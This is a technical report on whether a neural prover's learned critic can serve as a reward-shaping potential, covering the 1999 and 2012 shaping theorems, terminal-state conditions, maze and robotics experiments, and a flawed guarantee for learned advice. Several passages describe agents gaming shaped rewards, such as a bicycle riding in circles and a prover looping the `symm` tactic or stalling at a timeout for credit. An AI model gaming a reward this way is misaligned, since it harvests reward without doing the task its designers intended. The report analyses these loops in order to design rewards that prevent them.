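# Learned critics as shaping potentials in reinforcement-learning theorem provers

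## Proof search as reinforcement learning, and the fixed-potential theorem

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Researchers now build provers, programs that use neural networks to write these proofs, and many of them learn by reinforcement learning. The prover attempts a theorem, the proof assistant accepts or rejects the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to accepted proofs more likely. Some provers also contain a critic, a neural network trained to score how promising an unfinished proof is.

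Reward shaping, an older reinforcement-learning technique, adds smaller rewards along the way when the real reward is rare, but these can change what the program learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that the added rewards avoid this risk if the reward at each step is the change in a fixed function of the state, called the potential. A prover's critic is an obvious candidate for the potential because it already scores states, but the theorem covers only fixed functions, and training keeps changing the critic.

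### Lean as an environment

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for making decisions in sequence (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). An agent observes the state of an environment, its policy picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The aim is to find a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) explains how Lean fits this scheme. It describes AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

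The state is the proof state, which lists the statements still to be proved (the subgoals), each with its hypotheses. The action is a tactic, a single proof command that the policy writes as text. Lean runs the tactic and either reports an error or produces a new proof state. For example, in a proof of the theorem "if P and Q hold, then Q and P hold", the tactic `intro h` moves "P and Q" into the hypotheses under the name h and leaves "Q and P" to prove. Then `obtain ⟨hp, hq⟩ := h` splits h into hp, a proof of P, and hq, a proof of Q. Finally, `exact ⟨hq, hp⟩` combines them in the opposite order to prove "Q and P", leaving no subgoals.

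Lean builds a proof term from the tactics, a data structure that encodes the whole argument, and a small core program called the kernel checks that term. Lean also lets a user leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, but AlphaProof's environment rejects any tactic whose result relies on `sorry`. An episode begins with a theorem and ends when Lean has verified a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

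The task reward, which defines the aim, is commonly 1 for a proof the kernel accepts and 0 otherwise. AlphaProof instead gives a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs. The success reward is sparse because it comes only at the end of a proof, and almost never for a hard theorem. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), a typical case, the model generates 32 candidate proofs for each theorem, and Lean gives feedback only after it has compiled a full proof. The training method, GRPO, compares each candidate's reward with the group average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all 32 candidates earn the same reward. A reward of −1 per tactic comes more often but carries little more information, because it is the same for useful and useless tactics.

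Lean gives feedback on every tactic, but only on whether it is legal, not on whether it helps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes a failed attempt at a 2019 Olympiad problem about an unknown function. The model wrote out nine special cases of the given equation and then called `omega`, a procedure for linear integer arithmetic that cannot handle such a goal. Lean marked only `omega` as an error, because the preceding tactics were all legal, although they had not helped. A good critic would have lowered its score at some point in this sequence.

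### Three uses of a critic

Most published provers that have a critic use it to guide search through a tree of partial proofs, where the critic's scores determine which branch gets computing time next. AlphaProof and the prover in *VERITAS* (2026) both work this way. The *VERITAS* critic gives each partial proof a value between 0 and 1. The search moves down the tree while some child has a higher value than its parent, and otherwise requests new candidates at the current point. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) describes two related systems, HyperTree Proof Search from 2022 and LeanProgress, which predicts how far a proof has advanced. *Compile to Compress* (2026) trains its scoring network in rounds, and each version guides the search that produces training data for the next. A poor critic used to guide search wastes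 computing time but doesn't change the task reward.

Some recent provers do not need such guidance. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that the first approach to automating Lean proofs combined a trained tactic policy with tree search, and that some later systems replaced the explicit search with reasoning inside the model.

A critic can also make policy updates less sensitive to chance and to the difficulty of the theorem. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, does this by subtracting the critic's estimate from the observed outcome. At each step it computes r + γV(next state) − V(current state), where r is the reward, V is the critic, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This formula contains the difference of critic scores used in shaping, but PPO uses it to estimate how to change the policy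 and does not change the reward.

Finally, a critic could supply reward. The prover would receive an immediate reward for a tactic that raises the critic's score and a penalty for one that lowers it. None of the provers named above trains on a critic's score in this way, and this proposed use is the one this report examines.

### The theorem of 1999

Bonuses for progress have often led to unintended behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, quotes the standard example, a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded driving towards the goal but did not punish driving away from it, so the bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

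A prover can exploit the same kind of loop in Lean. The tactic `symm` turns the goal a = b into b = a, and a second `symm` turns it back. Suppose a critic scores one form 0.5 and the other 0.6, and the designer rewards only increases in the score. The prover can then apply `symm` repeatedly and receive a reward of 0.1 on every second application until the budget runs out.

The remedy is to charge for falls at the same rate. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number. Potential-based shaping adds to the task reward, at each step from state s to state s′, the amount

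F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse, that apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, no other kind of added reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment, though another kind may do so in an environment with special structure. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to changing potentials, under a condition on which version of the potential scores which state.

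The reason is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for episodes that end. Let an attempt pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, and let U be its return, the discounted sum of its task rewards. Step i has the discount γ^i, so the shaping reward at that step contributes

γ^i [γΦ(s_(i+1)) − Φ(s_i)] = γ^(i+1) Φ(s_(i+1)) − γ^i Φ(s_i).

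Now add up the steps from 0 to N − 1. Every intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign as the place where a step arrives and once with a minus sign as the place where the next step departs, and with the same discount both times. Only the two ends survive:

shaped return = U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the shaped return is U − Φ(s₀). The starting offset, −Φ(s₀), depends on the theorem but not on the policy's actions, so it shifts the return of every attempt at that theorem by the same amount.

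The running example is the three-tactic proof above, with γ = 1 and a critic that scores its successive states 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These scores are invented, and are low for such an easy theorem. A clumsier attempt takes a detour after `intro h`. It uses `by_contra hn` to assume the conclusion is false, which lowers the score to 0.3, then `apply hn` to return to the original goal, which raises it to 0.6. It then finishes as before, through a state that scores 0.8.

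| Step | Short proof | Shaping reward | Detour | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 → 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.2 → 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 → 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.5 → 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 → end (0) | −0.8 | 0.3 → 0.6 | +0.3 |
| 4 | | | 0.6 → 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 5 | | | 0.8 → end (0) | −0.8 |
| Sum | | −0.2 | | −0.2 |

In both attempts, the shaping rewards sum to the negative of the first score, or −0.2. With a task reward of 1 for a proof, both attempts therefore return 0.8 instead of 1. If the task reward is instead −1 per tactic, they return −3.2 and −5.2 instead of −3 and −5, so the short proof still returns 2 more than the long one.

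Klassen's slides give the original argument, which uses the Bellman equation, the rule that relates the value of an action to the value of what follows it. Let Q*(s, a) denote the best return obtainable after taking action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q*, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so the best action stays the same. The same identity holds for the value of any policy, so shaping preserves the ranking of policies, and a policy that is close to optimal in the shaped problem is equally close in the original.

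When γ = 1 the argument needs one more assumption, that every episode ends eventually. A prover's budget takes care of that.

The theorem allows any potential, but some are more useful than others. Ng and his co-authors suggested approximating V*, the best return obtainable from each state. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) shows that with V* as the potential, the best actions receive a shaped reward of exactly zero on average, and every other action immediately receives less than zero. If each tactic has a reward of −1, V* is minus the number of tactics left in the shortest proof. A tactic on that proof receives −1 but raises the potential by 1, so its shaped reward is 0. A tactic that changes nothing receives −1, and one that lengthens the remaining proof by a step receives −2. A critic trained to estimate returns looks like the natural stand-in for V*.

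The success reward is less helpful here. Lean's tactics are deterministic, so, ignoring the time limit, V* is 1 for every state from which a proof exists and 0 for every other state. Used as a potential, V* would penalize tactics that lead from a provable state to an unprovable one and treat all others alike, including aimless ones. A critic that estimates the prover's current chance of success separates states more finely than V*, which depends only on whether a proof exists.

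### Where an episode ends

Everything above assumes that Φ is zero at the last state. Grześ shows what can happen otherwise, using an example with two goals. The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first goal yields a shaped reward of 1000γ, while entering the second yields 100 + 10γ. The first goal therefore has the higher shaped reward for any γ above 10/99, even though its original reward is 0.

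Grześ had earlier proposed a milder fix, dropping the shaping reward on the final step, and explains in the 2017 paper why it fails. The total reward then still includes a leftover term from the state before the last. In the running example, a proof that finishes from a state with score 0.8 would receive more reward than an equally good proof that finishes from a state with score 0.6. The final state's potential has to be zero, and the shaping reward on the final step has to be kept. The tactic that completes the proof from the state with score 0.8 then receives a shaping reward of −0.8. This exactly cancels the shaping reward given in advance on earlier steps, and with the task reward of 1, the last tactic still has a net reward of 0.2.

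A critic that estimates the probability of finding a proof will not meet this condition by default, because it normally gives a finished proof a score of 1. The training code has to replace that score with 0.

The potential must also be zero when an attempt times out, which is easier to overlook. The state in which the budget runs out counts as the attempt's last state, so its potential must be zero there, even though the same state keeps its ordinary score in attempts that pass through it. Suppose the start state has a score of 0.2, and a designer zeroes the potential for finished proofs but keeps the critic's score at timeouts. One policy always stalls in a state with score 0.8 and times out, earning 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 without proving anything. Another proves the theorem half the time, earning 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and otherwise times out in a state with score 0.1, earning 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. Its average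 is 0.35, so it ranks below the policy that never finds a proof. With the potential at zero for both kinds of ending, the averages are −0.2 for the first policy and 0.3 for the second, so the policy that finds proofs ranks higher.

Kim and Yun come closest to the proposal in print. In an appendix, they define the potential as the probability that the proof written so far will end up as a valid one. They present this as an idealised model, claim no guarantee for their method, and never compute the probability in training. The potential is 1 at a finished proof and 0 after an error, which breaks the terminal condition. With γ = 1 and a task reward of 1, this does no harm, because the leftover term Φ(s_N) equals the task reward and only doubles it. But with a reward of −1 per tactic, the term would add a bonus for finishing that the task reward does not contain.

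In the model, every error-free tactic also raises the chance of success. This is true only on average over the legal tactics the policy might choose. A legal but misguided tactic can lower the chance, as `by_contra` does in the detour.

Kim and Yun train with fixed scores. Each tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and each tactic from the error onwards scores −0.1. They point out that, along any single attempt, such scores can be written as potential differences by setting Φ to zero at the end and working backwards. But different attempts then yield different potentials for the same starting state. An accepted proof of four tactics gives the starting state a potential of −4, while a rejected attempt of four tactics with its first error at the third gives it 0.3. The theorem requires one potential per state, so it does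 not cover these scores.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a second reason why a fixed potential is harmless. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and corrects the entries from experience. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but has Φ(s) added to each of its entries for state s before training. He proves by induction that, given the same experiences, both tables undergo the same corrections. The two tables' entries for a state therefore always differ by Φ(s), the same amount for every action, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing entries makes the same choices with either table. Using a fixed critic as a potential thus has the same effect as adding its values to the initial estimates, which experience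 then corrects.

In the running example, the second learner would start with 0.2 for every tactic in the first state and 0.5 for every tactic in the second. Scores for tactics in the same state begin to differ only once updates carry those of later states back to earlier ones.

The proof covers values stored in a table, and Wiewiora extends it to related algorithms such as Sarsa. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions against applying it to neural networks, arbitrary learning rules, or policies that depend on the absolute level of the values. A prover encounters too many proof states for a table, so it uses a network that shares parameters between states, and updating the value of one state also changes the values of others.

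Wiewiora also uses the equivalence to warn against low starting values. In tasks where the learner must first find a goal by chance, starting values below the true optimum can make the time to reach the goal exponential in the number of states and actions. Starting values above the optimum keep that time polynomial if the environment is deterministic, as Lean is. With a success reward, the optimal value of a provable state is 1, so a critic's estimate of a 20 per cent chance is below the optimum. An unshaped learner that starts from zero is further below it, so the warning is not a reason to leave the critic out. However, an accurate estimate of the present chance of success need not be the best potential for exploration.

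### What invariance leaves open

The theorem compares finished policies. It doesn't cover how fast a learner reaches a good policy or what the learner does if training stops early. Suppose the starting state has score 0.2 and some tactic leads to a dead end that the critic wrongly scores 0.9. The tactic receives a reward of 0.7 immediately, and the offsetting penalty of −0.9 comes only at the timeout. A sound tactic that leads to a state with score 0.1 receives −0.1 at first and is rewarded when the proof is complete. Over a whole attempt, the shaping rewards add up to the same total for both tactics, but a learner that has not yet linked the late penalty to the early choice will favour the dead end. No prover trains until its policy is optimal over all of mathematics, so this unfinished stage is the one that matters in practice.

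In a literature review, Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction between safety and benefit and finds far less theory on benefit. One experiment in the review shows that the two are only loosely connected. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved shaping with deep networks, although in theory the constant only shifts every return by the same amount.

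Experiments with denser rewards in Lean have had mixed results. With 64 attempts per problem, Kim and Yun's tactic scores raised the share of competition problems solved on the MiniF2F benchmark from 57.9 per cent with the success reward alone to 59.2 per cent. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, both versions reached 19 per cent. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tested three additions to the success-or-failure reward. One based on the number of tactics helped slightly. The other two, based on how each tactic changed the number of open goals and on the use of powerful automated tactics, did slightly worse than the plain reward. All of these are hand-made measures of progress, so the results are weak evidence about learned critics, but they give no reason to expect that rewarding a prover more often improves it.

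Shaping cannot make the kernel accept an invalid proof, however bad the potential, because the kernel checks the finished proof term and does not use rewards. A misleading critic can still change which proofs the prover looks for and finds. It can steer the prover toward unhelpful tactics, use up its budget and leave provable statements unproved.

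## Random potentials in a maze: the 2012 theorem on changing potentials

Every round of training revises a critic's scores, so a potential taken from the critic changes while the prover is still learning from it. An early view, that a potential has to settle before the learner can, goes back to the dissertation *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004), which proposed learning the potential from experience. Laud's method starts with a potential of zero everywhere, then raises or lowers a state's value when prior knowledge of the task suggests that the agent has made or lost progress. Laud considered the resulting rewards safe from the first step because they were potential differences, and expected the learner to converge to an optimal policy as long as the potential converged. Laud was less optimistic about shaping rewards in general, writing that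 if they keep changing, the shaped problem "is not defined" and the agent may not find a good solution.

A learner estimates the returns of its actions from past rewards, so if the rewards keep changing, its estimates are always somewhat out of date. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) points to a planning-based method from 2008 whose agent still reached an optimal policy, even though the method never forced its potential to settle. The paper's theorem explains how that can happen.

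### The time-indexed potential

Devlin and Kudenko give the potential a second argument, the time. Φ(s, t) is the score of state s at time t, and the shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. Each visit to a state therefore has a single score, the one in force on arrival. The agent receives that score on entering the state and pays it back on leaving. If the critic changes in between, the agent still pays back the old score.

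The proof follows one attempt through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with arrival times t₀, t₁, t₂, … and task rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …. Devlin and Kudenko write it for an attempt that never ends, whose unshaped return U is the sum of γ^j r_j over all steps j. With shaping, the return is

U_Φ = Σ_(j≥0) γ^j [r_j + γΦ(s_(j+1), t_(j+1)) − Φ(s_j, t_j)].

Splitting this into three sums gives

U_Φ = Σ_(j≥0) γ^j r_j + Σ_(j≥0) γ^(j+1) Φ(s_(j+1), t_(j+1)) − Σ_(j≥0) γ^j Φ(s_j, t_j).

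The first sum is U. The second becomes a sum from j = 1 once its terms are renumbered, and the third is the same sum plus its term for j = 0:

U_Φ = U + Σ_(j≥1) γ^j Φ(s_j, t_j) − Σ_(j≥1) γ^j Φ(s_j, t_j) − Φ(s₀, t₀).

The two remaining sums cancel, which leaves

U_Φ = U − Φ(s₀, t₀).

This is the 1999 result with a date on the starting offset. The step to action values is short. The value of taking action a in state s is an average of returns over everything that might follow, weighted by probability. If the agent arrived in s at time t, shaping lowers each of those returns by Φ(s, t), so it lowers their average by the same amount:

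Q*_Φ(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, t).

The agent has the score Φ(s, t) before it chooses an action, so the score is the same for every action. Even if the shaped values never settle, the differences between them stay constant, so the best action stays the best.

In the running example, the critic scores the three successive proof states 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose a round of training ends while the prover is in the second state, and the new critic raises that state's score to 0.6 and the third state's to 0.9. The first tactic has already received a shaping reward of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The second receives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, because the score subtracted is the one the second state had when the prover reached it. The third receives 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The rewards sum to −0.2, as with the fixed critic. Subtracting the new score of 0.6 instead would make the sum −0.3, a mismatch that can easily arise when several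 machines share the training.

When the potential changes during an attempt, a loop can temporarily gain shaping reward. For example, the tactic `symm` turns a = b into b = a, and applying it again turns it back. If the critic scores a = b at 0.5 on the first visit and a newer version scores it at 0.7 on the second, the round trip adds 0.2, whereas with a fixed potential and γ = 1 it would add nothing. The rest of the attempt then subtracts 0.7 instead of 0.5, which cancels the gain by the end.

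The starting offset also depends on when an attempt begins. If the critic scores a theorem at 0.2 this week and 0.6 next week, an equally good proof will return 0.4 less next week. The offset cannot favour one tactic over another within an attempt, but a training method that compares attempts begun under different critic versions has to account for it.

### The maze

Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with potentials that never converge and give no useful guidance. An agent had to cross a grid maze whose shortest route from start to goal took 41 steps. It received a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, and it started again if it had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps. The agent used tabular Q-learning with γ = 1. At first it chose a random action 40 per cent of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest value. The share of random actions fell to zero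 over the first 500 episodes.

Some agents learned without shaping. Others received a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time they entered a state. A third group received a random potential between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, so distant states tended to have higher potentials and the shaping rewards encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Every version ran for 1,000 episodes, and Devlin and Kudenko repeated the experiment 100 times.

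All the agents learned the 41-step route, but the shaped agents took longer. Devlin and Kudenko call this the first published case of a learner converging even though its shaping rewards were known never to converge. They regard the uniform potential as the worst possible kind for this maze because it contains no knowledge. The misleading potential is sometimes right, because parts of the correct route lead away from the goal.

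The delay is unsurprising given the size of the noise. The difference between two independent draws from 0 to 50 averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 20. A wasted step lowers the return by only 1, and the best possible return is about 60. To detect a difference of 1 under that much noise, the agent had to try the same actions in the same places many times.

A second experiment used a small coordination game for two agents. Pairs of agents trained with shaping settled only on Nash equilibria of the original game, which are combinations of policies where neither agent gains by changing its own policy alone. They also found the best equilibrium more often than pairs trained without shaping.

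### Why starting values no longer do the same job

Devlin and Kudenko also show that Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values fails once the potential changes.

They repeat Wiewiora's comparison, with the original potential Φ(s, t₀) added to the unshaped learner's table. At first this learner's entries for state s are all higher by Φ(s, t₀). Then both learners take action a and arrive in a state s′ whose potential has changed since the start. After this update, the gap between their entries for a is

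Φ(s, t₀) − αγ[Φ(s′, t′) − Φ(s′, t₀)],

where α is the learning rate, the fraction of the way that one update moves an entry towards its new target. For every other action in s the gap is still Φ(s, t₀). The tables no longer differ by a constant, and the two learners may choose differently from then on.

In the running example, let the learning rate be 0.1. The first state's score is 0.2, and the second state's score has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 during training. After both learners try `intro h`, the gap for that tactic is 0.2 − 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.18, while the gap for all other tactics is still 0.2. Relative to the other tactics, the shaped learner therefore rates `intro h` 0.02 higher than the other learner does, which could change which tactic it picks when the ratings are close.

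For a single agent that keeps learning until it converges, the disagreement is temporary and affects only what the agent explores before then. No choice of starting table would remove it, because nobody knows before training how the potential will change. Rewriting the table at each change would discard what the agent had learned. Devlin and Kudenko consider the difference an advantage, because a changing potential can pass on new knowledge throughout training. It can also pass on errors introduced when the critic is retrained.

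### What the proof needs

The scores cancel only if each step subtracts the same score that the previous step added. Bahrpeyma's restatement of the theorem adds the condition that each score must be available when it is used. A score computed later from newer data and inserted on only one side of the difference does not qualify.

The potentials also have to stay within fixed bounds. The proof splits one infinite sum into three, which is valid only if the sums converge. Bounded potentials and a γ below 1 ensure that they do. Laud had already noticed that a learned potential can grow without limit if the update rule treats a path from a subgoal back to itself as progress, because each update then sets the subgoal's value above its current value. A critic that estimates a probability stays between 0 and 1. A critic that counts remaining tactics needs a cap, although in an attempt of finite length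 any finite scores cancel.

The potential must be zero at the end of an episode. The 2012 proof does not include this condition because it assumes that episodes never end. However, the paper's maze experiment has a goal and a step limit, and uses γ = 1, so the proof's infinite sum does not strictly cover it. The finite sum that Grześ published in 2017 covers the experiment, and he notes that his analysis applies equally to changing potentials.

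Devlin and Kudenko's description of the uniform potential does not exempt the goal from the random draw. This would do no harm in the maze, because there is only one goal and a random potential there adds 25 on average whichever route the agent took. The misleading potential is zero at the goal, because the goal's distance from itself is zero. A timeout far from the goal does leave a small bonus, but the penalty for 1,000 steps outweighs it. In other tasks, a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can do harm. Grześ stopped a version of the same coordination game after two moves and showed that a large enough potential on the losing outcome turns that outcome into a new equilibrium.

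Finally, the learner has to choose actions by the differences between their values, not by the values' absolute levels. The usual rules do this, whether they always take the best action, occasionally take a random one instead, or choose with probabilities that depend on the differences. A rule with an absolute threshold fails this condition, for example if a prover gives up on any state whose best estimated return is below 0.3. A promising state with a true value of 0.9 and a critic score of 0.8 has a shaped value of 0.1, so the prover would abandon it, and a higher critic score would make this more likely.

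*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) combines the conditions on the potential into one. At each step t of an episode that ends at step N, shaping adds γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t to the remaining return, where Φ_t is the potential at step t. If the expected value of this amount does not depend on the action the agent takes at step t, the optimal policies stay the same. Under the 2012 theorem, the second term meets this condition because the agent knows Φ_t before it acts. Grześ removes the first term by setting Φ_N to zero. A potential that also depends on the action breaks the condition because the added amount then differs between actions, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains.

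The condition does not depend on tables, mazes or where the potential comes from, so a neural critic as it stands at time t can serve as Φ(·, t) as well as a random number can. But if the critic is trained on the prover's own attempts, its future scores depend on what the prover does now. Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee may then hold only for a larger problem whose state includes the learner.

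### From the maze to a neural prover

The maze resembles theorem proving in that its moves are deterministic, as Lean's tactics are. Its penalty of 1 per step matches AlphaProof's reward, and γ = 1 is a natural choice when every tactic should count equally. The maze is also a harder test in one respect, because its shaping rewards were far larger than the penalty for a wasted step. A critic that scores between 0 and 1 can add or subtract at most 1 at each step, which is no more than the task reward for a proof.

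In the maze, each state's random potential fluctuates around a constant average, because every draw for that state comes from the same distribution. The average is 25 in the uniform case and half the distance to the goal in the misleading one. Over many visits the table averages out the draws, leaving an effect close to that of a fixed potential, which the 1999 theorem already covers. By contrast, a critic's scores can move in one direction for a long time, for instance upwards as the prover improves.

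The theorem permits such drift because it compares all the actions in a state at the same time t, but a learner's estimates for those actions come from different times. Suppose two tactics are equally good, and the prover last tried the first when the critic scored their common starting state 0.2, and the second when the score had risen to 0.5. Its observed returns contain offsets of −0.2 and −0.5, so the first tactic looks better by 0.3 until the prover tries it again. In the maze such gaps average out, since every action in a state has the same distribution of offsets. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a potential need not converge, but it tests only random fluctuation, which is milder than drift.

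A prover also lacks repetition, since it may meet a given proof state only once. The maze agent made at least 41,000 moves in a world small enough for a table, so it could average out the noise in each entry. Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. When a prover's network learns values partly from its own earlier estimates, a changing potential keeps changing its training targets. Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem does not determine how well the network can track those changes.

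Even a perfect, unchanging potential can fail to help in practice. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. An agent whose table of values started at 0 learned the task quickly, but agents whose tables started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. With this potential, the best actions have a shaped reward of 0, so starting values of 1 make every untried action look better than the right one, and starting values of −1 let the agent settle on a poor action it tried early. Shifting the potential by a constant can correct the mismatch, but that requires knowing the initial estimates, which are harder to control in a network than in a table.

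The closest thing to a test with a learned, changing potential comes from robotics. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026), a vision-language model picks which of two images of a simulated robot is closer to the goal. A neural network learns a potential from these choices and continues to train alongside the robot's policy, which Müller and Kudenko justify with the 2012 theorem. They set the potential to zero at terminal states and keep it between 0 and 0.9 elsewhere. Because the goal reward is 1, the final step into the goal still has a positive reward after the previous state's potential is subtracted. They report faster learning on two sets of manipulation tasks, even though the small vision-language models they used often picked the wrong image.

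This is better evidence for a neural prover than the maze is, because both the policy and the potential are networks and the potential changes with training. But it doesn't quite test the 2012 formula, because Müller and Kudenko recompute the shaping rewards of all stored steps with the newest potential after each update. The policy therefore learns from one fixed potential at a time, rather than from the scores each state had when the policy visited it.

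## A potential learned from advice, and the error found in its guarantee

The 2012 theorem allows a potential to change in any way, as long as it scores only states. Advice about a task often concerns actions instead. A mathematician can recommend splitting a conjunction whenever one appears among the hypotheses, but would struggle to score every possible proof state. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) incorporates such advice by letting the potential score a state together with an action. The shaping reward then becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

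Using advice directly as such a potential can cancel the reward for following it. Suppose an expert recommends the same action in two successive states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. With γ = 1, the difference between the potentials is 0, so the agent earns no shaping reward for following the recommendation. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed learning a potential whose differences reproduce the advice. They claimed that this method, which later papers call dynamic potential-based advice, leaves the best policy unchanged. Five years later, a group that included Harutyunyan showed that the method can change the best policy.

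### From advice to potential

The advice takes the form of an extra reward R†(s, a), for example 1 for a recommended action and 0 for any other. While the agent learns its ordinary action values, it also trains a second table of values, Φ, with the negated advice as the reward. After a step from s to s′, the update is

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)],

where β is the second table's learning rate. If the policy stays fixed, the table settles where

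Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)],

with E denoting the average over what may come next. Putting this into the shaping reward gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a) + γ(Φ(s′, a′) − E[Φ(s′, a′)]).

The last bracket averages zero, so the shaping reward equals the advice on average. The minus sign is needed because a value function's reward is the current value minus the discounted next value, while shaping subtracts the current potential from the discounted next potential. In a proof of two tactics, both recommended, Φ converges to −2 for the first tactic and −1 for the second when γ = 1. With a potential of 0 at the end, each tactic receives a shaping reward of 1, as the expert intended.

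Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner and advice that favoured moves to the right or down. Agents that received the advice as plain reward did worse as training went on, because they found a loop of rewarded moves and stopped pursuing the goal. Agents with the learned potential learned faster than agents without advice.

The second task was cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, here for up to 10,000 steps. The advice was to push towards the side on which the pole leaned. In the last tenth of training, agents with the learned potential kept the pole up for 9,982 steps on average, against 5,115 without advice and 9,511 with the advice added directly. Each method used its own best discount factor. With γ = 0.8 for all three, the averages were 8,662, 5,115 and 6,357, in that order. The advice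 was good in both tasks, so neither experiment tested whether bad advice would change the agent's final policy.

### The error in the proof

The 2015 proof follows the pattern of the 2012 one. It starts from a state s and an action a, sets that moment as time 0, and cancels all the later potentials, which leaves the unshaped value minus Φ₀(s, a). Harutyunyan and colleagues then took Φ₀ to be the potential at the start of training. On that reading, if the second table starts with all zeros, the offset disappears and the agent can choose the action with the highest shaped value.

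But time 0 in the sum is the moment when the agent takes action a in state s, which may come long after training began. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, redid the sum with the clock written out. If the agent takes action a in state s at time t, the shaping rewards from then on add up to

Σ_(k≥0) γ^k [γΦ_(t+k+1)(s_(t+k+1), a_(t+k+1)) − Φ_(t+k)(s_(t+k), a_(t+k))] = −Φ_t(s, a),

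provided that the potential is bounded and, in episodes that end, zero at the end. The shaped value is therefore

Q_Φ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a).

The offset is the current potential. It equals the initial one only for the first state and action of the whole training run.

This offset differs between actions, unlike the offset from a potential on states, so it raises the value of an action with a low potential relative to one with a high potential.

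The method's algebra leads to the same conclusion. Once Φ has converged, −Φ(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of future advice rewards. Q − Φ is therefore the value the agent would have learned if the designer had added the advice directly to the task reward, as Randløv and Alstrøm did in their bicycle experiment. In the 2015 grid experiment, the learned potential did much better than directly added advice, presumably because training ended after 100 episodes, before the two methods became equivalent.

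Behboudian and colleagues used a four-cell grid as a counterexample. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal, the expert adds 1 for every move away from it, and γ is 0.3. If the advice counts as reward, an agent next to the goal gets 1 by finishing. It gets more by stepping away and coming back forever, at least 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10.

They trained agents 50 times with Sarsa, an algorithm that updates each value using the action the agent takes next, and capped episodes at 100 steps. Agents without advice found the best route, but those using the 2015 method did not settle on it. Raising the initial share of random moves from 10 per cent to 30 or 50 per cent made no difference, which rules out too little exploration as the cause.

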